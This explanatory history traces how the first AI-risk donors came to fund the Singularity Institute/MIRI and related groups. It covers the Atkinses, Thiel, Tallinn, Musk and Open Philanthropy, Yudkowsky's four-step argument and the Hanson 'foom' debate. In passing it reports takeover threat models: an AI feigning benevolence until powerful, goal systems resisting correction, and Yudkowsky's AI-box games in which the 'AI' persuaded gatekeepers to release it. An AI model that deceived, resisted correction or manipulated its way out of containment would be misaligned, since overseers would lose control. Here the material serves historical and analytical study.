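# How the First Major AI Risk Philanthropists Were Persuaded

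## What were the first funders asked to believe, and by whom?

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and cause catastrophe or extinction. It is one of several existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between about 2000 and 2016, a handful of wealthy people began funding work on AI risk, when hardly any researchers worked on it full time.

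The first funders were a couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who helped start a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving to it about five years later, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, began around 2009. Much larger sums came in 2015 from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

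### Who was asking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, did most of the asking in the 2000s. He founded the Singularity Institute with the Atkinses, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Popular Science's 2018 profile of Tallinn, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, reports that Yudkowsky had already written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts when Tallinn came across his work in 2007.

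Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the subject an academic base at Oxford, where he ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 to 2024. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he complained that people treat humanity's future as a topic for idle speculation even though their beliefs about it shape present decisions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, became involved only in the mid-2010s, as leader of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that distributed Musk's money. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, Tallinn co-founded FLI, so by then an earlier donor was among those trying to persuade others.

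The Singularity Institute was cheap for donors this wealthy to fund. Its staff told GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld in 2007, that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and the whole visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month (GiveWell 2011). The annual conference made a small surplus.

### The case in four steps

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is the institute's most compact statement of its case. For a fuller overview, it refers readers to a book chapter drafted by Yudkowsky (2006). The institute's argument is as follows.

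1. Machines could exceed human intelligence. The paper offers no date. It concedes that AI researchers have badly underestimated the difficulty of their task since the 1950s, and replies that old mistakes do not show that AI will never succeed. Better algorithms, cheaper computation and very large datasets give today's researchers advantages that their predecessors lacked. Nor is the human mind a natural ceiling: people are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest that could.

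2. They might then improve themselves quickly. An AI that can do AI research could improve its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier. This is recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Two pressures pull against each other here. A better AI is better at finding improvements, but the easiest improvements go first. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the first pressure to win, partly because they took software to be the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. An explosion too fast for people to react to is a hard takeoff.

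3. Capability does not bring human values with it. The danger in the paper is indifference, since people need energy and materials for which an AI may have other uses. An AI with the wrong goals might also feign benevolence until it was powerful enough to drop the act. And it would have no reason to correct itself. The paper's illustration is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people; most goal systems, on this view, would protect themselves from change in the same way. How to give a powerful AI goals that match human values is the value alignment problem. Yudkowsky's older name for an AI with such goals was "Friendly AI", which he set out at length in 2001 (Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*).

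4. Work on safety must therefore start early. If the explosion is sudden, researchers and governments will have no time to develop safeguards once it begins. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI promises large benefits and a competitive edge to whoever builds it. They proposed research whose value compounds, such as the theory of systems that rewrite their own code while keeping their goals. They hoped for guarantees about what a machine is trying to do, even where nobody can guarantee what it will achieve. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue would not prove that it beats Kasparov, but it might show that the program searches for winning positions.

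Even a donor who accepted all four steps would have no reason to fund the Singularity Institute without also believing that this particular group could do something useful about the problem. The paper covers this only briefly. It lists the institute's early research, staff and conferences, and says that the institute is too small to do all the work itself.

The earliest backers also heard a different pitch. In January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which set 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and said 2005 would be better. In 2001 his *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave the institute's long-term purpose as bringing the Singularity about directly. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a referenced chronology, the purpose on the institute's tax forms from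 2000 to 2006 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, and human survival entered the wording only in 2010. The chronology also says that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. So the third step, which carries most of the danger, was still taking shape when the Atkinses gave their money. The word "Friendly" shows that the machine's values already mattered to the founders, but the Atkinses were backing an attempt to build the AI, whereas by 2010 the institute was mainly asking donors to help make it safe.

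### Where the case met resistance

The second step drew the longest dispute. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated it on a blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of Bostrom's institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and its sequels in more than 700 pages.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools, keeps the gains to itself, and emerges able to undercut most industries at once. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public its first mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but lost most of its funding in the early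 1970s and dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson explained this by arguing that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community. He also thought that leaked information and shared standards keep a leader from pulling far ahead, as they did with farming and industry.

Yudkowsky answered that the important variable is how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why an AI should have more of this cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

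One failed team is weak evidence about machines that redesign their own minds, and the rise of human brains is also a single case. But the answer mattered a lot to donors. If Hanson was right, AI could change the world without any one project getting far ahead of the others. People would have more time to notice trouble and respond, and the argument for funding a tiny institute years in advance would be much weaker.

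People disputed the fourth step in simpler terms. Popular Science reports that some people who care about AI safety themselves complain that it is too early to restrict a superintelligence nobody yet understands. Others told the magazine that the subject draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Terah Lyons, then head of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, pressed for work on near-term problems but added that some of them are precursors of the later ones. The institute's paper had answered the objection that it was too early in 2010, by pointing to the size of the stakes and the uncertainty about dates. That is a reason to hedge, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend or on what.

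A more practical objection to the third step is that people could keep the machine locked up. From 2002, Yudkowsky ran chat sessions in which he played an AI in a box and another person played the gatekeeper. He says he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five sessions. Five games, reported by one of the players, cannot settle whether containment works, but they do show that some people who had agreed to keep the AI in the box let it out.

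The missing step concerns the charity itself. Ian Turner, commenting on a GiveWell (2010) post, asked what would happen if a group trying to reduce existential risk ended up causing the catastrophe. Another commenter, Paul Crowley, replied that a donor need not be confident of success, so long as the expected effect on the risk is favourable. Turner's worry had some force against an organisation founded to build a self-improving AI. Crowley's reply works only if the donor can judge whether the expected effect is favourable, which is what Turner doubted.

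Yampolskiy (2021) later classified objections of this kind in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He takes a side in the debate, comparing the objections with other forms of scientific scepticism and suggesting ways to reduce them among AI researchers.

### Hearing, believing, giving once, giving steadily

Saying that somebody "persuaded" a funder conflates four events: hearing the case, believing it, giving once and giving steadily. These can happen years apart and may have different causes.

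Tallinn went through all four in order. He found one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 and spent most of a year reading the rest. By the end he was convinced, and he wrote to Yudkowsky to say so. After their first meeting, he wrote a small cheque. In December 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match other people's gifts to the institute up to $125,000. The appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, included his endorsement.

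In the 2010 post, Karnofsky accepted that AI might pose enormous risks but did not rate the Singularity Institute a strong giving opportunity. Whether he counts as partly persuaded depends on whether persuasion means belief or donations. Thiel gave steadily, but his giving eventually ended. Timelines describes him and his foundation as important funders until 2015, and MIRI now lists the foundation among its past contributors.

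Tax filings and grant databases record the gifts in the four events, but most of the evidence for what funders believed comes from their own accounts, often given years later to a sympathetic listener. A first gift is weak evidence of belief, because $5,000 from a founder of Skype could just as well have been a way to learn more. Repeated gifts and signing a public appeal are stronger evidence.

### The first gifts

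The Atkinses' contributions are the least documented. MIRI's *Top Contributors* doesn't include them, but it lists only people who gave $5,000 or more and wished to appear. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the institute's tax filings, starts with 2002.

Thiel's first gift matched other donors' contributions between December 2005 and February 2006. *SIAI* reports $125,000 from him in 2007, but its 2006 entry comes from a discussion with the institute. Popular Science is the only source for Tallinn's $5,000. The year is inferred from the magazine's remark that its reporter had dinner with Tallinn nine years after Tallinn met Yudkowsky.

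The 2015 gifts are easier to check. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists both Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant and the $10 million programme that Musk funded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) adds that Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority cause that March, five months before the award.

| Funder | Year | Recipient | Amount | Channel | What the figure rests on |
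|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | 2000 | Singularity Institute | No figure found | Founded it with Yudkowsky | Founding: Timelines |
| Peter Thiel | 2005–06 | Singularity Institute | Up to $100,000 | Match for other donors' gifts | Secondary chronology: Timelines |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 2009 | Singularity Institute | $5,000 | Cheque after meeting Yudkowsky | **Press report only**: Popular Science |
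| Elon Musk | 2015 | FLI | $10 million | Programme of research grants | Another funder's record: Good Ventures |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2015 | FLI | $1,186,000 | Addition to the first round of Musk's programme | Funder's own record: Good Ventures |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Thiel's depended on how much other people gave. Musk's covered a whole programme, and FLI planned to award about $6 million of it in the first round. Open Philanthropy's grant went into that same round, so the two 2015 gifts were not independent.

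The size of a first gift was also a poor predictor of later giving. By April 2026 MIRI credited Tallinn with $1,631,447, including any matching funds he drew in, and the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000.

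## Who paid before 2009, and what persuaded Peter Thiel?

The Singularity Institute's first money came from people who already shared Yudkowsky's hopes. He belonged to the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts who were arguing about AI and existential risk by 1996. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was also a regular on their mailing list. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of that year's Wikipedia article on the institute, the two met there and had taken part for several years before founding the institute. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list that she had joined at the end of 1998, mostly read without posting, and met her husband there. She moved from Germany to the United States in July 2000, the month the institute was founded, and became one of its directors.

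According to the Wikipedia article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins both thought that people could, within a few decades, build an AI able to improve its own design, so Yudkowsky did not have to introduce the Atkinses to the idea. Both men thought this would take enough effort and resources, and a donor could help provide the resources.

### What the Atkinses were paying for

In 1999 Yudkowsky invited the Extropians to join a new mailing list. His invitation, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described its members as people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In September 2000 another Extropian, Natasha Vita-More, asked whether the new institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, quoted this answer without objection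 and added only that John Smart was working on "other stuff" such as conferences and spreading the idea.

That post is better evidence of a donor's motives than most of what survives from this period, because Atkins wrote it at the time and for people who knew him. The institute acted on the same plan. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant for a self-improving AI, and shelved it within a year. Its staff had concluded that inventing a language showed they didn't yet understand the theory.

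The Atkinses' support ended in November 2002. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes a message in which Brian Atkins blamed a long series of personal financial problems. He stressed that the couple's view of the institute had not changed, and they stayed on the board. The fellowship had paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year, and the couple had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year. If the fellowship had paid $24,000 a year since the institute's founding, it had cost about $54,000 in cash.

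Yudkowsky then described the donor he needed. He dismissed most large foundations because he thought their interests were too narrow for a maverick project, their funding cycles were too slow, and their committees were afraid of looking foolish to each other. A small foundation would be better if one or two founders controlled it and could decide quickly without answering to anybody. He considered individuals even more likely to fund the project.

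By 2002, Yudkowsky had largely given up on the big foundations and was looking for people who could act on a strange argument without having to persuade their colleagues. This matters for the later cases, because the few rich technologists who found AI risk appealing and the established philanthropies that didn't had not heard the same pitch.

### Small donors and a move to California

No such person appeared for three years. An earlier major donor covered four months of the fellowship, and small gifts kept the institute going. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), a bulletin by the institute's new executive director, lists every donor for March and April 2004. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and two others gave $200 each. Five people had also signed up to give a combined $280 a month. The total for the two months was about $9,200, three quarters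 of it from Evans. Six years later, Evans joined Tallinn in matching other people's gifts.

The bulletin also sought $10,000 in matching funds for what it called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The drive raised $35,000 between July and October, more than planned, according to the Wikipedia article.

By now the institute's offer to donors had changed a little. Emerson still promised the world's first artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's, but the institute now said it would not start building until it had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. The same bulletin said that greater intelligence would make every humanitarian problem easier, including Alzheimer's and AIDS, so a gift to the institute was a rare chance for "rational philanthropy". The accounts would not show whether a donor gave because of the hope, the danger or both.

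In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. Thiel's first matching campaign opened ten months later.

### How much Thiel gave

Timelines credits Emerson's time as director with winning Thiel's support, but does not describe how Thiel and Yudkowsky met. The first dated link it gives between them is the 2005–06 matching campaign, in which other donors gave enough for Thiel to pay the full $100,000 match. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006, before the campaign closed, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford that May.

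A matching gift suits a donor who is interested but not yet sure, because he pays little if few others give and he learns how much support there is. Thiel made another in May 2007, when he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. The $125,000 recorded for him that year is less than his half, perhaps because other donors did not give enough to draw the whole match or because some of his money arrived later.

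AI was one of several unusual causes Thiel backed, and apparently not the one he backed most. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports anti-ageing research. That was 35 times his first match for the institute. In April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the new Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea.

In 2018, Popular Science reported that Thiel's foundation had given the institute $1.6 million in total. That matches MIRI's donor list after rounding, although the magazine may well have got its number from MIRI. The total has barely changed since then, which fits the evidence that he had already stopped giving. The donations were large for the institute, though not for Thiel. Spread over the ten years from 2005 to 2015, they come to about $160,000 a year, twice the salary that the institute was paying Yudkowsky in 2011.

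### The Summit

The Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012, gave Thiel a social role as well as a financial one. On the eve of the 2007 Summit, he held a party for perhaps 100 guests at his house in San Francisco. Ronald Bailey was there, and his interview for Reason, *'Technology Is at the Center'*, grew out of that weekend.

The programme covered much more than AI risk. At the 2009 Summit in New York, Thiel sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey. De Grey was a founder of the Methuselah prize for anti-ageing research and had joined the institute's advisory board in 2004. Thiel's interests in longevity and AI involved many of the same people, so a donor who came for longer life would hear about AI as well.

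AI safety events also brought together people who wanted to build AI. In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a book about Demis Hassabis, says that Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a safety lecture. The two were the scientific founders of DeepMind, an AI company started in 2010.

The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012. Timelines quotes Joshua Fox, who approved of the sale because he thought the event had always been off-topic for the institute. He may have been right as far as its research was concerned, but the off-topic part may have been much of what attracted donors with Thiel's interests.

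### Danger, promise or people?

Bailey asked Thiel why he supported the institute. Thiel answered that it was "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". In his philanthropy, he generally looked for work that would benefit everybody but that no market would pay for, because the benefits were spread thinly or lay 20 to 40 years away. He said governments and universities neglected such work when it was too unconventional. He called the institute a great example, and said research on radical life extension was similarly underfunded.

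None of this requires much confidence in the institute's four-step case. On the first step, Thiel told Reason that a Singularity was possible, but he would not say it was going to happen. It might come through computers, biotechnology, nanotechnology or enhanced human brains, and he did not know which. He thought AI might be centuries away if computer chips stopped improving. He declined to put a probability on the Singularity. He said nobody in the early twentieth century could have given the odds of a communist revolution, yet people would have done well to worry about one.

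The comparison shows that Thiel was thinking about danger. He said that some aspects of technology were terrible, that people had to choose which technologies to be careful about, and that he wanted the overall direction to be positive. He did not mention the institute's third step, machines with the wrong goals. The danger he described in most detail was that the wrong people would get there first.

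Bailey asked Thiel about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for giving up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel thought that if decent people gave them up, the Chinese military or terrorists might develop them instead, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. He thought the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". The institute shared his doubts about a ban but wanted the safety problem solved first, and going faster leaves less time for that.

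Bailey was interviewing a self-described libertarian for a libertarian magazine, and his question about Joy invited an attack on regulation. Thiel might have stressed other things to Yudkowsky. Two years later, on the panel in New York, Thiel gave a warmer account. The New Atlantis reports him saying that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

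The simplest reading is that Thiel accepted only part of the institute's argument. He thought the subject was important and neglected, and that the institute's people were bright enough to be worth backing. Investors treat start-ups in much the same way, since a small stake in a talented team can make sense even if the plan is probably wrong. The promise of faster technology attracted him to the cause, while fear of a misaligned AI seems to have influenced him least.

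### Why he stopped

Thiel's own comments suggest at least two reasons why his support ended around 2015.

One is that he came to see powerful AI as far off. The forum post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his answer to an audience member who asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk was. Thiel said he was "super pro-technology in all its forms", and that general AI would be a political event more than an economic one, like aliens landing. The poster took him to mean that AI was a real issue but very distant. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he was preoccupied with technology moving too slowly. He called *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, "hyperoptimistic", and rejected the idea that the future arrives automatically. Kurzweil had joined the institute's advisory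 board in 2004.

The other reason is that the people disappointed him. By January 2023 Thiel was describing the institute as a group that had pushed an accelerationist and utopian view of technology, with a little caution. He recalled that when he got back in touch with many of them around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and the group had become something like an escapist Burning Man camp.

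This fits what he said in 2007, so it is probably not just hindsight. But it can't be the full explanation, because the institute had published its case for caution by 2010 and he kept funding it for about five more years. He may also have stopped because his rule was to look for causes that nobody else would fund, and in 2015 Musk and Open Philanthropy put more than $11 million into research on AI risk. Thiel has not said that this influenced him.

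The separation seems to have lasted. A later post on the same forum, *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, introduces Thiel's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. The post's author believed that Thiel had not been very active in those circles for about a decade.

### The Oxford route

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford depended less on any one person's enthusiasm. The Atkinses' money troubles had put Yudkowsky's whole income at risk, whereas much of FHI's research staff worked within a university programme, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. FHI listed that programme among its main lines of work in a January 2015 notice, alongside the Alexander Tamas Fellowship, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and core research. Money of this kind usually reaches researchers through academic appointments and committees, made up of the sort of people Yudkowsky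 had expected to worry about looking foolish. Bostrom could offer them a philosopher's credentials and a broader subject than one project to build an AI. He also had ties to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, having joined its advisory board in October 2004, the year before FHI opened.

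## How did Yudkowsky's online writing persuade Jaan Tallinn?

Jaan Tallinn, the institute's next important donor, found Yudkowsky's argument online rather than through Thiel's social circle or Bostrom's university. He read it alone for months before writing to Yudkowsky.

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia and first used a computer at 14, when a schoolmate's father let a few pupils use the machines at his office. Some of those pupils later joined him in writing the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. eBay bought Skype for $2.6 billion in 2005, which made Tallinn tens of millions of dollars, and within a few years he was looking for something else to do. He later told a Singularity Summit audience that he had probably just finished the most successful project of his life.

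### A thousand essays on a phone

According to Popular Science, Tallinn started with Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", which opens with a series of milestones in the history of life: the first self-copying molecule appeared three and a half billion years ago, brains in the human line began to grow four million years ago, civilisation is ten thousand years old, and the computer is fifty. Yudkowsky then predicts that this history will end in less than thirty years. The opening is striking, but it only extends a trend without explaining why the acceleration should continue, and anybody can pick milestones that get closer together.

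In a public conversation in San Francisco in 2018, the host asked Tallinn which early arguments had persuaded him most. Tallinn named recursive self-improvement, and said he had read about it on Overcoming Bias, the blog Yudkowsky had earlier shared with Robin Hanson.

The blog was awkward to read because the two men's posts alternated, Yudkowsky liked cryptic links, and the comments were long. So Tallinn wrote a program that collected Yudkowsky's writings, put them in date order, labelled each link so that he knew whether to follow it, and cut off the comments where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He described the program in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an April 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and a colleague. Popular Science reports that it also formatted everything for his iPhone.

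The cut-off saved time, but it usually gave Yudkowsky the last word and removed objections he had ignored. The program also separated his posts from those of Hanson, his most persistent critic, so the collection on Tallinn's phone contained mostly Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Tallinn may well have read Hanson too, through the links or on the blog itself.

Tallinn eventually emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers. He agreed that preparing for an AI more intelligent than people was "one of the top tasks for humanity". Soon afterwards he flew to the Bay Area for other meetings, and the two talked for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near Yudkowsky's home. Yudkowsky told the magazine that Tallinn "genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he said was very rare. Tallinn then wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque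 for $5,000.

### Where the accounts differ

The magazine's version and Tallinn's own, eight years later, disagree on several details.

| | Popular Science, 2018 | Tallinn to Hsu, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When he found Yudkowsky's writing | 2007 | 2008, or perhaps 2007 |
| His position at Skype | Had sold his shares | Still worked there |
| Why he sent the email | Had finished the last essay | Realised that Yudkowsky wrote faster than he could read |
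| When the two met | Soon after the email | 2009 |
| When he was won over | While reading | "Sold" after the meeting |

The dates fit together better if Tallinn started reading Yudkowsky in 2008 rather than 2007. According to the magazine, he read for most of a year and met Yudkowsky soon after he finished, so a 2007 start would probably put the meeting in 2008. But there is fairly good evidence that they met in 2009. Tallinn gave that year himself, and in the same interview he said he had begun this work about seventeen years earlier.

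If Tallinn started reading in 2008, he would also have been reading during Yudkowsky's long dispute with Hanson that November and December. Yudkowsky's post on recursive self-improvement, the argument Tallinn names, appeared on 1 December. Anyone who finished reading before then would have missed the post, although Yudkowsky had made the same argument in his 2006 book chapter.

The disagreements about Skype and about what Tallinn read first are easy to resolve. He could have sold his shares and kept his job, and "Staring into the Singularity" could have caught his interest before the blog posts convinced him.

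Yudkowsky's essays probably convinced Tallinn of the danger, and their meeting helped lead him to donate. The best evidence is Tallinn's email, because he wrote it at the time and already agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger in it. He told Hsu that the meeting convinced him he needed to do something about it. The four-hour conversation could also have helped him judge whether Yudkowsky would use money well.

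### Why improvement might feed on itself

Yudkowsky's argument begins with a limit on human progress. People have always improved their tools for thinking, and their discoveries help them make further discoveries. But every gain still depends on the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago and which nobody has been able to redesign.

A capable enough AI could rewrite the software it uses to make discoveries. Each new version could then find changes that the earlier one would have missed, and the limits of the human brain would not slow the cycle.

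The outcome depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round raises the AI's ability by 10 units. If each later round gains half as much as the one before (5, 2.5 and so on), the total never passes 20. If each gains a fifth more, the total is about 260 after ten rounds and almost 1,900 after twenty. Progress stays steady only if each round gains almost exactly as much as the last.

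This is why Yudkowsky expected one of two extremes. A later forum post, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarises his claim that a process good at developing other processes should, when applied to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion of ability. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected the cascade to push an AI close to the limits of its current hardware, not to produce infinite growth. Even that much growth could easily be enough to justify a donor's worry about extinction.

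A commenter on that post objected that an AI able to improve itself would not necessarily set off a cascade. The example above shows how the commenter could be right. If the return on each round of improvement starts high and then falls, progress would be rapid at first but then stall.

Other readers denied that the feedback was new. They pointed out that people had long used their brains to choose mates, which shaped the next generation's brains, and that engineers had used computers for decades to design faster ones. Choosing mates takes many generations to change the brain, though, and faster computers did not change the engineers' brains. Still, both examples weaken the claim that a self-improving AI has no historical precedent.

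### What Hanson doubted

Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another, but he thought the resulting bursts of improvement happened only sometimes and usually ran out quickly. By his count, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, no more than three bursts in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

His main objection was that even a powerful burst of improvement need not put one small group in charge. He listed about fifteen factors that determine how far a leader gets ahead. The lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors need each other's products, and also through the leaks and shared standards he had already mentioned.

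Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but put most weight on the speed of the feedback. He later titled a post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart's team could use better software to write better software, but their brains stayed the same. An AI could also upgrade its equivalent of a brain.

Yudkowsky also tried to say what kind of invention would justify such a large claim. It would have to be comparable to the appearance of animal or human brains, or clearly larger than farming. The dispute was largely about whether a self-improving AI would meet this demanding standard. Neither man could measure what mattered most, which was how much an improvement made inside one project would help that project make the next.

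Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question again in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson led 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so some of the swing may be due to who stopped voting. Hanson thought the swing probably reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

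The audience split almost evenly after hearing both men make their case, though the vote can't show who was right. Tallinn, by contrast, had been convinced after reading mostly one side's writing.

Hanson's objection also affects when a donor should give. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and, if they saved their resources, would have more to work with. He said people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, though he allowed for exceptions.

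Researchers were still working on the basic idea of self-improving software six years after the Millbrae meeting. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) proposed definitions of such software and analysed the computational limits that might restrict it.

### Looking for bugs

In the 2018 conversation, Tallinn explained how he judges arguments. He looks for a bug, as he would in a program. If he can't find one, he gives the argument some probability. He said this had helped him evaluate the claims of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute".

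Tallinn tests an argument by asking whether a machine could understand it, or whether its author is using metaphors to conflate different ideas. The method comes from his work as a programmer. Programmers have to specify every step, and he thought this had taught him to notice when other people left steps out.

This is a good way to catch an ambiguous word. A chess program that gets better with practice is improving itself in one sense, but it isn't getting better at programming. An argument for an intelligence explosion that relied on that sort of improvement would be flawed. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by specifying an AI that rewrites the software it thinks with.

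The test is also fair to outsiders. Yudkowsky was self-taught, but Tallinn read his writing for most of a year. A donor who judged ideas by their author's credentials might never have read it.

But a valid argument can start from a false premise. If each improvement makes the next one larger and nothing interrupts the process, ability will keep growing. That reasoning is valid, but Hanson objects that its assumptions may not hold in the real world. To test that objection, Tallinn would have needed evidence about how inventions happen and how quickly they spread, which a closer reading of Yudkowsky would not have supplied.

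Tallinn's comparison with programming has the same weakness. He said programming had made him humble because he would be confident that a program worked, then run it and discover that it didn't. Nobody could test Yudkowsky's argument that way in 2009, so Tallinn might have missed an error however carefully he looked.

The test also doesn't measure how likely the conclusion is. If an argument has four steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 41 per cent. If each is 50 per cent likely, the probability is about 6 per cent. Both arguments could be free of bugs. Tallinn understands this. When Hsu asked him in 2026 to explain exactly how an AI might escape, he was reluctant, because almost any detail he added would make the scenario less likely.

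A donor doesn't need to be certain to give. Even the 6 per cent would more than justify $5,000 if the danger was human extinction and the money had a reasonable chance of helping. The gap between the two numbers matters more when a donor is deciding how much of a fortune to give, or whether to spend it on AI before other dangers.

By 2018, Tallinn had heard other arguments in which he found no flaw, so he had spread his probability across more possible outcomes. One argument was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, might produce AI that was as capable as people but could not understand its own workings. Such an AI would not pose the immediate danger of a runaway process in a laboratory, but people would no longer be the best planners on the planet. Tallinn said he missed the days when there was "one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong".

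In *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, an interview Palladium published about a decade after Tallinn met Yudkowsky, Tallinn was interested in the possibility that people and AI would improve AI together, with no clear moment at which the AI took over. He was unsure whether deep learning would lead all the way to general AI, and his median date for its arrival was in the 2040s, assuming no other disaster came first. By 2026 he was asking Hsu to picture an AI company that replaced its staff with AI until no people were left.

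The last two versions still include the feedback loop, but a sudden explosion inside a single machine is now only one possibility. Tallinn therefore remained concerned about AI even as he became less confident in the scenario that first convinced him. This could be a careful response to changing evidence. It could also reflect the company he kept, because the people who joined AI safety introduced him to new ways things could go wrong. But he also talked to sceptics. He told Palladium that he had met several very famous ones and, after an hour's conversation, found little to disagree about. In 2011 he discussed the institute's case at length with Karnofsky but didn't persuade him.

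Fear seems to have played little part. Tallinn told Hsu that he believes, when he reasons about it, that humanity is in a horrible predicament, but that he doesn't really feel it intuitively and doesn't lose sleep over AI. Some of his friends think he would be more effective if he did.

Trust in Yudkowsky is harder to rule out. Somebody who spends most of a year reading one writer is bound to form an opinion of the writer as well as the arguments. In 2026 Tallinn said he still respected Yudkowsky and had not seen him be completely off base about anything. That trust may have begun during the reading, when Tallinn was deciding whether an argument had a flaw or he had failed to understand it. If so, Yudkowsky earned it through his writing, because Tallinn had no other reason to listen to him.

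### Lending his reputation

Once Tallinn decided the arguments were sound, he saw that the people making them struggled to get others to listen. His career had given him what he called a brand, and he could use it to lend credibility to ideas that others would otherwise dismiss.

Tallinn's warnings about AI persuaded Huw Price, a philosopher who had run the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney and became the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. Tallinn talked to him about the danger when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. The Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* describes a chance encounter with Tallinn as the start of Price's interest in existential risk.

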